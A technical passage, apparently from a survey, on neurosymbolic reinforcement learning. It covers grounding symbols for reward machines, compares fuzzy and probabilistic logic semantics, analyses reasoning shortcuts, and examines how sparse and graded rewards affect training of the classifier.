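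This does much more harm in long episodes. Suppose the task is G ¬lava, the agent stays safe for 30 steps, and an untrained grounder gives "lava" a probability of about 0.2 at every step. Product semantics and the probabilistic automaton both give the formula 0.8³⁰, about 0.0012. The logarithm in the loss compensates for this small value, so the derivative with respect to "not lava" is −1.25 at each of the 30 steps. Gödel semantics gives 0.8 and trains only the step at which "lava" is most probable. Łukasiewicz semantics gives max(30 × 0.8 − 29, 0) = 0, with zero gradient everywhere. For "always" over n steps, the Łukasiewicz gradient is nonzero only if the average value exceeds (n − 1)/n. With ten steps, about one in 3.6 million combinations of values meets this condition.

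Gödel semantics also reinforces only one explanation of the reward at a time. In the three-image sequence, the probabilistic automaton mostly reinforced the grounder's mistake of taking the empty cell for the pickaxe, but it also pushed the probability of "pickaxe" in the second image from 0.20 towards 0.28. Gödel semantics reinforces the mistake and leaves the prediction for the second image unchanged.

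Other methods send no gradient through the logic. As Umili and Capobianco describe them, these methods keep the formula in ordinary true-or-false form, use abduction (reasoning back from an outcome to an explanation) to correct the grounder's predictions, and periodically retrain the grounder on the corrections. In the unrewarded version of the two-step episode, the grounder's best guesses are pickaxe and then door, which would have earned the reward. A simple repair rule would choose the most probable pair that fits the outcome, here door and door at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and train on both as full-strength labels, even if the first image really showed an empty cell. Finding the best repair also requires searching a set of candidate sequences that grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

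### Evidence from classifying image sequences

In the usual test, each sequence consists of images, such as handwritten digits, that stand for symbols. The model receives the formula and one yes-or-no label per sequence. Researchers can measure *sequence accuracy*, the share of sequences the model classifies correctly, and *grounder accuracy*, the share of images it matches to the right symbol.

The T-ILR experiments compared its grounder accuracy with that of the 2023 fuzzy automaton. On 20 formulas with two mutually exclusive symbols and sequences of up to four images, T-ILR averaged 87.9% and the fuzzy automaton 84.1%. When symbols could be true together, the averages were 83.7% and 76.8%. The gap widened on harder tasks. With four exclusive symbols and sequences of up to 20 images, T-ILR reached 60.5% in about four minutes of training, while the fuzzy automaton reached 25.3% in about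 45 minutes, with some runs hitting the one-hour limit.

T-ILR's lead in these results was probably due in large part to poor training of the competing fuzzy automaton, so it is weaker evidence for Gödel semantics than it seems. The group's 2026 paper compares the original automaton with a later version. The original combined the values of its accepting states in a fuzzy "exclusive or" for positive examples. The later version sums them, compares the sum with the label using ordinary cross-entropy, and renormalises the state values at every step. On digits with eight symbols, the original reached a grounder accuracy of about 20% and the later version about 92%. Andreoni and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the loss function.

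The improved version comes from LTLZinc, a 2025 benchmark by Lorello, Lippi and Melacci. LTLZinc generates image sequences from LTLf formulas combined with other constraints, such as arithmetic comparisons between images. Its training procedure pre-trains the classifier on labelled images and also uses labels for the images, the constraints and the automaton's next state. A good score on it is therefore not evidence that a method can ground symbols from outcomes alone. Supervision on the automaton's next state also excludes methods that have no automaton. For their own tests, Andreoni and colleagues kept LTLZinc's three parallel streams of images but removed the extra constraints and all labels except those for whole sequences.

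They combined one to four Declare rules, such as "whenever A occurs, B must follow later", and each rule added two symbols. They tested two sets of rules on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, with sequences of two to ten steps. Each test used 1,000 sequences, a fifth of them held out, and ten runs. For direct evaluation, the averages over the four settings were:

| Symbols | Product: grounder / sequence | Gödel: grounder / sequence | Łukasiewicz: grounder / sequence |
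|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 99.9% | 94.9% / 96.6% |
| 4 | 97.7% / 98.9% | 62.2% / 90.0% | 64.0% / 90.6% |
| 6 | 93.3% / 97.0% | 32.1% / 88.6% | 49.2% / 89.3% |
| 8 | 89.2% / 96.0% | 19.9% / 86.2% | 37.6% / 87.7% |

Product semantics is clearly the best choice. T-ILR scored exactly the same as plain Gödel evaluation in every test, so its refinement layer added time without improving the results.

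The bottom row also shows that sequence accuracy can be misleading. With eight symbols, Gödel semantics classified 86% of the sequences correctly but named only a fifth of the images correctly, compared with one in eight for random guessing. Most random sequences probably break at least one of the four rules, so a model can score well by nearly always answering "violated". A recurrent network with no logic classified between 82% and 89% of the same sequences correctly. In a separate test, the researchers chose formulas for which the two answers were roughly balanced, and the sequence accuracy of Gödel semantics with eight symbols fell to between 50% and 57%.

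Next, they compared product semantics without an automaton against the improved fuzzy automaton and NeSyA. The times in the table are for the logic alone, per pass through the training data:

| Test | Measure | ∂LTLf, product | Fuzzy automaton | NeSyA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 symbols, 2–10 steps (mean of four settings) | grounder accuracy | 89.2% | 88.9% | 87.6% |
| | sequence accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
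| | time | 0.06 s | 3.5 s | 7.8 s |
| 4 symbols, 200 steps | grounder accuracy | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| | sequence accuracy | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| | time | 0.008 s | 3.7 s | 5.9 s |
| 8 symbols, 200 steps | grounder accuracy | 95.6% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
| | sequence accuracy | 94.7% | 86.3% | 92.9% |
| | time | 1.6 s | 23.8 s | 32.6 s |

The three methods are nearly tied on accuracy in most settings, so exact probabilities gave no clear advantage over the product approximation. NeSyA did worse on one set of rules with eight symbols (on digits, its grounder accuracy was 88.4%, against 92.7% for ∂LTLf). Andreoni and colleagues do not establish why.

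The difference in time is large, and it excludes the time for building the automaton. An automaton processes a sequence one step at a time, whereas a program can compute "always" and "eventually" for all steps at once. The four-symbol formula uses only those two operators, so ∂LTLf's time on it barely changed between 20 and 200 steps. The eight-symbol formula also contains "until", which ∂LTLf evaluates in a backward loop, and its time grew about tenfold over the same range. Even the slowest case in the table is manageable. Over the 30 passes used for the long sequences, NeSyA's logic would take about 16 minutes and ∂LTLf's 47 seconds.

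Umili and Capobianco compared their matrix layer with NeSyA and the fuzzy automaton on 20 Declare formulas over two digits. They trained on all sequences of one to five images and tested on sequences of 10 and 15. At both test lengths, their layer did much better than the fuzzy automaton and slightly better than NeSyA. They left out the three runs of every ten with the worst training accuracy. They also report only sequence accuracy, which doesn't measure whether the grounder learned the right symbols.

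Their second test used the surveillance videos, with eight sequences for training and three for testing. Every frame was labelled as meeting, moving together or neither, which gave much more supervision than one answer per sequence. The score was macro F1, the average over the three classes of a measure that accounts for both missed detections and false alarms. At their best learning rates, the matrix layer and NeSyA both reached 0.85, against 0.78 for a transformer and 0.56 for a recurrent network. The spread across runs was 0.11 for the matrix layer and 0.20 for NeSyA. The tie is more credible than any ranking, because there were only three test sequences and the learning rates were compared by their test scores.

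### Choosing for an agent's own episodes

Reinforcement learning differs from these experiments in ways that favour the automaton. The automaton's belief over states gives the policy information about what remains to be done, whereas direct evaluation produces a single number for the whole formula, which does not show whether the pickaxe or the door is still missing.

The automaton also fits the rewards better. One forward pass gives a predicted reward for every step of an episode. Direct evaluation works backward from the end of the sequence, so in general it has to run again for each step, 30 times for a 30-step episode. Its value also shows only how far the formula is satisfied so far, so it cannot distinguish a task that is not yet finished from one that has become impossible to finish. The automaton represents these as different states with different rewards. The task's author could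 write additional formulas for these cases, but this amounts to writing parts of the automaton by hand.

The speed of ∂LTLf matters more for a task like visiting ten places, whose automaton has 1,024 states, than for tasks with a few symbols and a handful of states, where the automaton takes little time. For the larger task, product semantics is a reasonable way to train the grounder, with a separate true-or-false automaton to track the agent's progress. A program can build this automaton one state at a time as the agent reaches new states.

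Among the automata, the one-symbol version suits environments like the grid world, while NeSyA's guards are better for those where many symbols can be true at once. The fuzzy automaton's main advantage is avoiding weighted model counting, but it was the least accurate of the three methods on long sequences with eight symbols. The evidence against Gödel and Łukasiewicz semantics probably applies to reinforcement learning too, since their missing gradients come from the formulas and not from the data.

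The near-tie between the other methods may not carry over to reinforcement learning. In the tests by Andreoni and colleagues, every symbol was equally likely at every step, so each run supplied thousands of examples of each symbol. An agent that starts with a random policy mostly sees empty cells and may rarely reach the door. The episodes it learns from also depend on the grounder, because the policy acts on the automaton state that the grounder helps compute.

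## Checking whether the specification can fix the symbols' meanings

The grid world's any-order task (visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door) gives the same rewards if the grounder swaps "pickaxe" and "door". This ambiguity comes from the specification, so the task's author can check for it before training. The check lists the ways a grounder could systematically misname the symbols and counts those that leave every reward unchanged.

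### Shortcuts as mappings of the alphabet

Let P be the set of symbols. A mapping α from P to P describes a grounder that outputs α(p) whenever the true symbol is p, so the identity mapping describes the correct grounder. For a trace x, let α(x) be the trace with each symbol p replaced by α(p), and let M(x) be the sequence of outputs that the reward machine emits while reading x.

- α is a *reasoning shortcut* on a set of traces D if it is not the identity and M(α(x)) = M(x) for every x in D.
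- α is an *unremovable reasoning shortcut* if it is not the identity and the equation holds for every possible trace over P.
- A symbol p is *ungroundable* if some unremovable reasoning shortcut sends it to a different symbol.

Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo introduced ungroundability in a 2023 paper on digit sequences. In a 2024 paper, Umili and colleagues added unremovable shortcuts and a method for finding them. Whether a mapping is a reasoning shortcut on D depends on the episodes the agent has seen, but whether it is an unremovable shortcut depends only on the specification, because a program can generate every trace over P without any information about what the symbols look like.

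A one-to-one mapping other than the identity is a *symbol permutation*. A mapping that sends two symbols to the same one is a *symbol collapse*. Five symbols allow 5⁵ = 3,125 mappings, of which 120 are one-to-one (the identity and 119 permutations) and 3,005 are collapses.

A shortcut that cannot be removed does not lower the reward the agent can get. The machine reads α(x) instead of x but still emits the correct reward at every step, so its state and the current observation together are still Markovian, and a policy that acts on this pair can be optimal. The harm comes when somebody reuses the grounder. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights but always stops when it should, because it has to stop for both. In an ambulance, with a rule that allows crossing red lights in an emergency,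 the same system would drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

Choosing a different relaxation of the logic does not remove these shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues note that probabilistic and fuzzy methods agree whenever the grounder is certain of its symbols. A grounder that confidently gives the wrong symbols therefore fits the data equally well with either kind of method.

### Three counts by hand

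For small tasks, a few well-chosen traces are enough to find every mapping that works. The proofs below use only whether a trace satisfies the task. Distance-based rewards would give the same counts of working mappings, because these mappings also preserve the distance to completion.

**Any order.** The trace pickaxe, lava, door completes the task, so the renamed trace must too. It has only three steps, so α must send the three targets to the three targets in some order, which gives 3! = 6 possibilities. The trace gem, lava, door does not complete the task, but its renamed version would if α sent "gem" to the same target as "pickaxe". Putting the gem in place of the lava or the door rules out the other two targets in the same way, so α can only send "gem" to "gem" or "empty". The same argument applies to "empty", so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities for these two symbols. All 6 × 4 = 24 combinations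 work because none of them changes how many different targets the agent has visited.

**Fixed order.** The agent must visit the pickaxe, then the lava, then the door. The only three-step trace that completes this task is pickaxe, lava, door, so α must leave all three targets unchanged. Replacing any target with "gem" or "empty" makes the trace fail, so α cannot map either symbol to a target. That leaves 1 × 4 = 4 mappings, all of which work because "gem" and "empty" never affect the machine.

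**Any order, but never the gem.** The targets can again exchange meanings in six ways. "Gem" must stay "gem", because the trace gem, pickaxe, lava, door violates the task, and the renamed trace would satisfy it if α sent "gem" to anything else. "Empty" cannot become "gem", because the trace empty, pickaxe, lava, door satisfies the task and the renamed trace would violate it. "Empty" cannot become a target either, for the same reason as before. This leaves 6 mappings.

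| Task | Mappings that work | One-to-one | Merging two symbols | Ungroundable symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | 24 | 12 | 12 | all five |
| Fixed order | 4 | 2 | 2 | gem, empty |
| Any order, never the gem | 6 | 6 | 0 | pickaxe, lava, door |

Each count includes the identity, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the count in each row. Requiring the fixed order and also forbidding the gem would leave only the identity, because each symbol would then have a different role.

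The collapses all merge "gem" with "empty", two symbols that do nothing in the task. Merging two targets would lose information that the machine needs and would be inconsistent with the rewards. When the agent can observe every trace, the any-order task therefore permits harmless collapses and more serious permutations, because all six namings of the targets give an equally low loss. If the random initial weights favour no output over another, a grounder that learns the task has a one-in-six chance of naming the targets as intended.

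The same reasoning explains why the grounder in *Visual Reward Machines* failed to distinguish the pickaxe from the gem. In that task, the door and the lava each have their own role, so the only mappings that work are the identity and the one that swaps the pickaxe and the gem.

### Searching for the mappings automatically

For an arbitrary machine, a program has to do this check. The obvious method applies each of the 3,125 mappings in turn and tests whether the renamed specification is equivalent to the original. The search algorithm of Umili and colleagues also starts with all the mappings, but it tests them on traces of increasing length and drops each one as soon as it fails.

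Every mapping begins with the traces of length one. If it changes any output, the algorithm rejects it for good, since a mapping that fails on a short trace also fails on every longer trace that starts the same way. If it passes, the algorithm extends its traces by one symbol and tests again. Two rules limit the extensions:

- The algorithm does not extend a trace x if x and α(x) have both reached *absorbing* states, which no symbol can leave. The two outputs agree and can never change again.
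- It does not add the symbol p to x if this would leave the machine in the same state both for the original trace and for the renamed one. Whatever follows would have the same effect as it would without p.

The first rule is a special case of the second, since every symbol leaves an absorbing state unchanged. The first rule only saves the program from trying the symbols one by one. A mapping with no traces left to extend has passed every relevant test, so it works on all traces.

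In the any-order task with distance-based rewards, the five traces of length one leave only the mappings that send targets to targets and non-targets to non-targets, which are 3³ × 2² = 108 of the 3,125. Traces of length two, such as (pickaxe, lava), rule out mappings that send two targets to the same symbol, which leaves 24. Traces of lengths three and four rule out no more. The algorithm tests each surviving mapping on 47 of the 780 traces of length four or less. With a reward only for completing the task, 24 mappings would still remain, but none of the 3,125 would be rejected before length three, because no shorter trace completes the task.

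The printed pseudocode does not implement this procedure. It stores the original trace again instead of the extended one, so the traces never get longer. It also deletes every mapping that has nothing left to extend, even though that condition proves the mapping works. Fixing only the first error would make the program delete every valid mapping and return an empty list. A correct version needs a separate list for the mappings that have passed.

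Even the version described in the paper's prose can run forever. The second rule stops a trace when a symbol leaves the state unchanged, but not when the machine returns to an earlier state after several steps. Suppose the task is "whenever the agent visits the pickaxe, it must later visit the door". Alternating between pickaxe and door changes the state at every step, so the algorithm would extend that trace forever. The tasks in the paper avoid this problem because their machines never return to an earlier state.

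The standard test for whether two automata are equivalent also handles these cycles. A program runs two copies of the machine side by side, feeding p to one and α(p) to the other, and records each pair of states it reaches. The mapping works if and only if both copies give the same output in every pair. An eight-state machine has at most 64 pairs, and each pair has five successors, so testing all 3,125 mappings takes at most about a million steps.

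### What the algorithm found

Umili and colleagues applied their algorithm to the eight formulas they used as reinforcement learning tasks, all of which have five symbols. Each product in the table's third column is the number of ways to exchange the targets multiplied by the number of ways to rearrange the forbidden and irrelevant symbols within their own groups.

| Formula | Mappings that work | Why | Search | Brute force |
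|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ F b | 54 | 2 × 3³ | 0.20 s | 270 s |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | 24 | 6 × 2² | 1.02 s | 668 s |
| F(a ∧ F b) | 27 | 1 × 3³ | 0.18 s | 214 s |
| F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F c | 4 | 1 × 2² | 0.88 s | 586 s |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c | 8 | 2 × 1 × 2² | 0.20 s | 416 s |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d | 8 | 2 × 2² × 1 | 0.18 s | 432 s |
| F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c | 4 | 1 × 1 × 2² | 0.19 s | 370 s |
| F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d | 4 | 1 × 2² × 1 | 0.19 s | 382 s |

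The four tasks without avoidance average 27.3 ± 17.8 mappings, and the four with avoidance average 6 ± 2, where ± gives the spread across formulas. The search took 0.6 seconds on average for the first group and 0.2 for the second, while brute force took 434.6 and 399.7 seconds. On individual formulas, the search was about 650 to 2,400 times faster. Part of this gap is due to the slow brute-force baseline, which took over a tenth of a second per mapping.

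Umili and colleagues conclude that harder tasks are easier to ground. The products suggest a simpler explanation, that the number of remaining mappings depends mainly on how many symbols have no role in the task. Three irrelevant symbols can rearrange or merge in 27 ways. Forbidding one of them leaves 4 ways, and forbidding two also leaves 4. Umili and colleagues also take 27 remaining mappings out of 3,125 as a sign that the tasks suit symbol grounding, but which mappings remain matters more than how many. F(a ∧ F b) leaves 27, and all of them map a and b correctly. F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c leaves only 8, but half of them swap a and b.

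### What the count leaves out

**Limited exploration.** The count assumes that the agent sees every possible trace. Suppose an agent with the fixed-order task and distance-based rewards has visited only the pickaxe and empty cells. The rewards identify the pickaxe, but the grounder can still label an empty cell "empty", "gem" or "door", since a door does nothing until the agent has been to the lava. The three kinds of cell the agent has not visited can each take any of the five symbols, so 3 × 5³ = 375 mappings fit, compared with 4 on complete data. More exploration can remove the extra mappings. Reducing the count below 4 requires information beyond the single formula, such as more tasks over the same symbols or a few labelled observations.

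Some traces may be physically impossible, so the agent will never observe them however long it explores. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from a self-driving benchmark with 20 yes-or-no detectors and eight reachable combinations of driving actions. After Xu excluded impossible situations, such as a light that is red and green at once, the green-light detector no longer affected the result for the four combinations that include moving forward. A check on the formula alone would miss this ambiguity.

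The grounder classifies observations, so it can label two observations of the same symbol differently, which no mapping α can describe. Consider a grid of 25 cells with one pickaxe, one lava cell, one door, one gem and 21 empty cells. In the any-order task, the grounder can label each of the 22 non-target cells either "gem" or "empty". This gives 6 × 2²², or about 25 million, ways of labelling the grid that predict every reward. Only 24 of them are renamings, which give all the empty cells the same label. The others work equally well for this task, but a later task that uses the gem could need all 22 labels to be right.

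The grounder can also be undecided. In the driving example, it could split its probability evenly between "pedestrian" and "red light" when it sees either, and the system would still stop every time. Marconato and colleagues call this a non-deterministic shortcut. The matrix layer penalizes such indecision between targets over time. If the grounder gives the pickaxe and the door 0.5 for each of the two symbols, the layer treats the two steps as independent and computes only a 0.5 chance that the agent has been to both places. The received reward contradicts this, so training pushes the grounder towards one definite naming, though not necessarily the right one. The layer does not penalize indecision between "gem" and "empty" in this way.

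When several symbols can be true at once, the grounder outputs a set of symbols, and a shortcut can map any set to any other. With five symbols this allows 32³², or about 10⁴⁸, mappings, too many for any program to list. Even with one symbol per step, ten symbols have ten billion mappings, which makes the algorithm's first step impractical.

### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

A solver can check whether the specification fixes the symbols' meanings without listing every mapping. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the question as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a program looks for values of variables that obey a set of rules. Each kind of observation is a variable, its value is the symbol the grounder gives it, and the rules come from the specification. The specification fixes the meanings if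 the problem has exactly one solution.

In one of their examples, wrong readings can satisfy the rules if the grounder may read two different digits as the same number. The variables are the handwritten digits 0 to 4, and the rules are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The grounder could read 0 and 1 correctly but read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. The first reading gives 2 and 4 the same value, and the second gives 1 and 3 the same value, so requiring a one-to-one mapping leaves only the correct reading.

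Most of the paper assumes one-to-one mappings. Under this assumption, a natural test is to swap each pair of symbols and check that every swap breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that a specification with a unique solution always passes this test, but that passing does not guarantee a unique solution. In their counterexample, three variables take the values 0, 1 and 2. The second must be one more than the first and the third one more than the second, counting 0 as the number after 2. The intended solution is (0, 1, 2), and swapping any two of its values breaks a rule, so the specification passes. But (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which change all three values, also satisfy the rules.

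The same thing can happen in a temporal task. Suppose a patrol robot receives a reward whenever it reaches the next place in the cycle pickaxe, lava, door, pickaxe. Swapping two of the names reverses the direction of the cycle, so the error shows up in the rewards. But if the grounder calls the pickaxe "lava", the lava "door" and the door "pickaxe", the direction and every reward stay the same. An author who tested only swaps of two symbols would wrongly conclude that this specification is unambiguous.

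Deciding whether a set of constraints has only the intended solution is coNP-complete. A single unintended solution, or shortcut, proves that the constraints are ambiguous and can be checked quickly, but no known method can quickly rule out all shortcuts in every case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is believed to be harder. The proofs encode arbitrary logical formulas as constraints, so they do not show that the problem is equally hard for task automata.

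The solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark rule sets from visual arithmetic, visual logic and driving, stopping at 10,000 solutions. Requiring one-to-one mappings removed all the shortcuts in only two of the eight. In another, it cut the number of shortcuts from 35 to 1, while both driving sets still had at least 10,000. Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples as constraints for the driving and visual-logic sets, so those counts are higher than complete training data would give.

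### When symmetry accounts for the alternatives

The rotation in the patrol task is a *symmetry* of the rules, meaning a one-to-one renaming that turns every solution into another solution. If symmetries connect all the solutions, the shortcuts are the same mistake under different names. Symmetries always connect unremovable shortcuts that are permutations. If two permutations each preserve every output, applying one after the other does too, so each permutation turns solutions into solutions.

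Collapses break this pattern, because no one-to-one renaming turns a correct grounder into one that merges two symbols. In the any-order task, twelve symmetries divide the 24 mappings into two groups of twelve, the one-to-one mappings and the collapses. Of the 276 pairs of mappings, 144 (52%) combine a one-to-one mapping with a collapse, so no symmetry connects them.

Xu uses this share of unconnected pairs as a general measure but applies it to a smaller question, where a solution assigns values to all parts of a single example so that the rule gives the observed output.

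| Rule | Solutions | Symmetries | Pairs that no symmetry connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects match in colour, shape and material | 12 | 24 | 0% |
| Of three objects, exactly two match in colour and shape | 162 | 36 | 82% |
| Driving decisions (eight cases) | 294 to 812,250 | 2 | 99.7% to 99.9999% |

Under the first rule, renaming the colours, shapes and materials consistently turns any solution into any other. Under the second rule, the matching pair can be objects 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, and no renaming of colours and shapes turns one of these cases into another.

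The high percentages for the driving rules are partly due to Xu's definition of a symmetry, which allows reversing a detector's yes and no but not exchanging two detectors. Swapping pedestrians and red lights therefore counts as unexplained by symmetry. When exactly one symbol is true at each step, the same swap would be an ordinary renaming, so these percentages do not carry over to the grid world.

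Xu's symmetries also allow a separate renaming for each part of an example. Takemura and colleagues use one renaming for all parts, which does not fit examples that combine colours with shapes. For the two-object rule, using a single renaming leaves 91% of pairs unconnected instead of 0%. A single renaming is right for a task automaton, though, because the same grounder labels every step of the episode.

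A specification can determine every symbol in principle and still leave single examples ambiguous, which the count for the whole specification does not show. No renaming of the digits preserves every sum of two digits, yet a sum of 8 could be 3 + 5 or 4 + 4. Similarly, the pickaxe-then-door task with the symbols pickaxe, door and empty has no unremovable shortcuts, but seven different symbol sequences could explain one rewarded three-step episode.

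Xu also trained digit classifiers on sums and products without labels for the digits, with ten runs per task. The runs made 94 mistakes in which wrong digits gave the right answer. All 94 occurred when the product was 0, and none at the other 48 results tested. This fits the arithmetic, because if one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the mistakes moved to the new value. Independent errors at the classifiers' own error rates would have produced 6.2 of these mistakes per run, but there were 9.4, so training adds to the ambiguity in the rule.

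Absorbing states in a task automaton have the same effect. Once the agent has finished the any-order task or touched a forbidden gem, every further symbol gives the same output, so observations from the rest of the episode provide no evidence about what the symbols mean.

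## Training the classifier and the policy in one loop

In reinforcement learning, the agent has to collect the grounder's training episodes itself, using a policy that is still learning. That policy takes the grounder's estimate of the automaton state as part of its input. *Neural Reward Machines* alternates between having the agent act for a while and training the grounder on the recorded episodes. The agent then continues with the improved grounder.

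### The procedure

Umili and colleagues described this loop in 2024 and used it again in the 2026 *DeepDFA* paper:

1. Write the task automaton into the matrices μ, T and R and freeze them. Give the grounder random weights.
2. At each step, pass the observation through the grounder to get a probability for each symbol, and update the belief over automaton states.
3. Give the policy the observation together with the belief, and let it pick an action.
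4. Record the observation and the reward that the environment returns, and update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, run the recorded observations through the grounder and the matrices. Compare the predicted rewards with the recorded ones, and adjust the grounder's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new grounder.

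In the coordinate version of the eight-state grid-world task, the policy takes ten numbers as input, two for the position and eight for the belief. In the image version, a small convolutional network condenses the image into features, and the policy receives those features along with the belief.

The 2024 experiments used advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which one network chooses the actions and another estimates how much reward is still to come. When an action turns out better than the estimate, training makes it more likely. A2C updated the policy every five steps. The grounder trained once every 120 episodes, or 83 times in a run of 10,000 episodes, with up to 100 passes through its data each time. If an episode lasts 30 steps, A2C updates the policy 720 times between one round of grounder training and the next.

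Pannacci and colleagues change step 2 by using the grounder's most probable symbol at each time step to rewrite the formula into what remains to be done. The policy therefore receives a definite remaining task instead of a belief. Rounding to the most probable symbol discards the grounder's uncertainty, but it also keeps small uncertainties from adding up over a long episode.

### How the grounder and the policy depend on each other

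An untrained grounder returns almost the same probabilities for every observation. The belief then depends on little more than the number of steps taken, so it gives the policy almost no memory of what has happened in the episode. The agent collects its first 120 episodes in this condition.

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco warn in the 2026 paper that this early data is likely to be of low quality. The rewards are poor because a random policy seldom finishes a task, but a random policy also visits much of the grid. A good policy takes the same short route every time, which gives the grounder no evidence about cells off that route. This is a reason to train the grounder on all the episodes collected so far, as they describe, rather than only the latest ones.

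The grounder's errors affect the policy through the belief. Suppose the agent steps on the pickaxe and the grounder labels it "empty". The belief still has all three visits outstanding, so the policy may send the agent back to the pickaxe, where it gets no further reward. If the environment gives reward for partial progress, the recorded episode shows the reward rising at a step where the matrices predicted no change. The next training round uses this mismatch to correct the grounder.

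Consistently swapped names do no damage here, as the previous section explained, but a swap in the middle of training would. The belief entry for "only the pickaxe visited" would then stand for "only the door visited", and the policy would have to relearn what to do with it. Both namings fit the rewards equally well, so the loss does not favour keeping the current one. In practice, an established naming probably won't change, since gradient descent would have to pass through much worse groundings to reach the other one.

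The alternation is simplest with algorithms like A2C, which learn from fresh experience and then discard it. Off-policy algorithms keep old steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. Each stored step would include a belief computed with the grounder of that moment, which may have changed by the time the step is reused. One could store whole episodes and recompute the beliefs, but this would require running the grounder again from the start of each episode. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco leave this to future work. They also warn about counterfactual experience, a popular technique for reward machines that generates extra steps by working out what would have happened in a different machine state, because these steps will be wrong if the grounder is wrong.

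### Two reward schemes for the same task

The any-order task (visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door) has eight automaton states. A *sparse* scheme gives a reward of 1 in the state where all three visits are done and 0 in the other seven. The *graded* scheme is the distance-based one described earlier, in which a state's value is higher when fewer visits remain.

Umili and colleagues describe their graded rewards as potential-based shaping, in which each state has a number called its potential and the reward for each move is the change in potential. Ignoring discounting, the total reward so far is the current state's potential minus the starting state's. This total depends only on the current automaton state, so a Moore machine can reproduce it. The agent also gains nothing by leaving a state and returning to it, because the changes in potential cancel.

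Graded rewards give the grounder much more evidence than a sparse reward does. Suppose an agent first reaches the three targets at steps 10, 20 and 30 of a 30-step episode. With five symbols, there are about 9.3 × 10²⁰ possible symbol sequences. The sparse reward at step 30 shows that the last observation was a target and that the other two targets came somewhere before it, which leaves 8.6 × 10¹⁷ sequences. Graded rewards also mark steps 10 and 20 as first visits and show that the first nine observations were all "gem" or "empty". This leaves about 1.6 × 10¹³ sequences, roughly 55,000 times fewer than with the sparse reward.

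### How sparse rewards cause collapse

If one episode in a hundred succeeds, a grounder that labels everything "empty" predicts the right outcome for the other 99 without having learned anything about the grid. A grounder that labels everything "pickaxe" does just as well, because the automaton never reaches the end of the task with only one symbol.

Cross-entropy gives some protection against this. A grounder that is completely certain of "empty" assigns probability 0 to the one success, so its loss on that episode is infinite. But a slightly less certain grounder avoids the infinite loss. Suppose every episode lasts 30 steps and the loss covers only the final outcome. A grounder that gives each target a probability of 0.0083 on every observation predicts completion with probability 0.01. Its average loss is 0.056 per episode, and "empty" can still be its most likely label for every observation.

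The high initial loss makes this solution attractive. An untrained grounder that assigns every symbol probability 0.2 at every step predicts that the agent will complete the any-order task within 30 steps with probability 0.996, because the matrices treat each step as a new chance to be on a target. This gives an average loss of about 5.5. Collapsing to "empty" lowers the loss to 0.056, which is 99% of the improvement that a perfect grounder could achieve, so only the last 1% requires telling one image from another.

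The direction of the initial error depends on the task. For a chain of 15 visits in a fixed order, the same untrained grounder would predict success within 30 steps only about 0.02% of the time. Its predictions already match the failures on this task, so it receives almost no gradient from them.

### What failed episodes contribute

Umili and colleagues claimed in 2024 that with a sparse reward, unsuccessful episodes give the grounder no feedback. This is too strong, as an earlier section noted, and in the calculation above the failures even produce a large gradient, though one that leads towards collapse. Whether they also carry useful information is a separate matter, and counting mappings can settle it. As in the previous section, assume that the grounder gives all cells of one kind the same name, which allows 3,125 mappings. The table shows how many fit the any-order task's rewards after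 different experience:

| Episodes the agent has seen | Sparse reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,125 | 3,125 |
| One success: empty, pickaxe, lava, door | 270 | 60 |
| Every possible failure, no success | 2,399 | 24 |
| Every possible failure and that one success | 24 | 24 |

With sparse rewards, failures alone are nearly useless. They leave 2,399 mappings, and 2,375 of these never use the name of at least one target, so no episode could succeed under them. One success eliminates all 2,375. But a success alone still leaves 270 mappings, including some that call the pickaxe "empty" and the empty cell "pickaxe". Adding failures reduces the 270 to 24, the minimum for this task. Three failed episodes are enough if, in each, the agent visits everything on the grid except one target.

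The 2024 claim is therefore nearly true of failures considered alone, but false of failures considered alongside a success. However, the count includes only groundings that fit perfectly, and gradient descent may converge to the collapsed solution long before it finds one of the 24.

Graded rewards make learning depend much less on the agent finishing the task. An episode that reaches the pickaxe and the lava and then runs out of time still has two rises in reward, and from enough such episodes the grounder can narrow the possibilities to 24 mappings even if the agent never finishes. The always-"empty" grounder also loses its advantage, because every episode that touches a target contradicts it. Graded rewards supply the available evidence sooner, but the grounder still can't get below 24 mappings because the names of the three targets remain interchangeable.

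Some failures are informative even without graded rewards. In a task with a forbidden symbol, touching it makes the task impossible, and a three-valued scheme gives a reward of −1 at that step. Since nothing else can cause this penalty, it works almost like a label on a single observation, and the policy incurs it often early in training. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* describes such penalties as immediate and unambiguous. In two of the eight standard tasks, however, there are two forbidden symbols, and the penalty doesn't show which one the agent touched. Pannacci and colleagues found that their grounder converged faster and more consistently on tasks with a forbidden symbol than on tasks without one.

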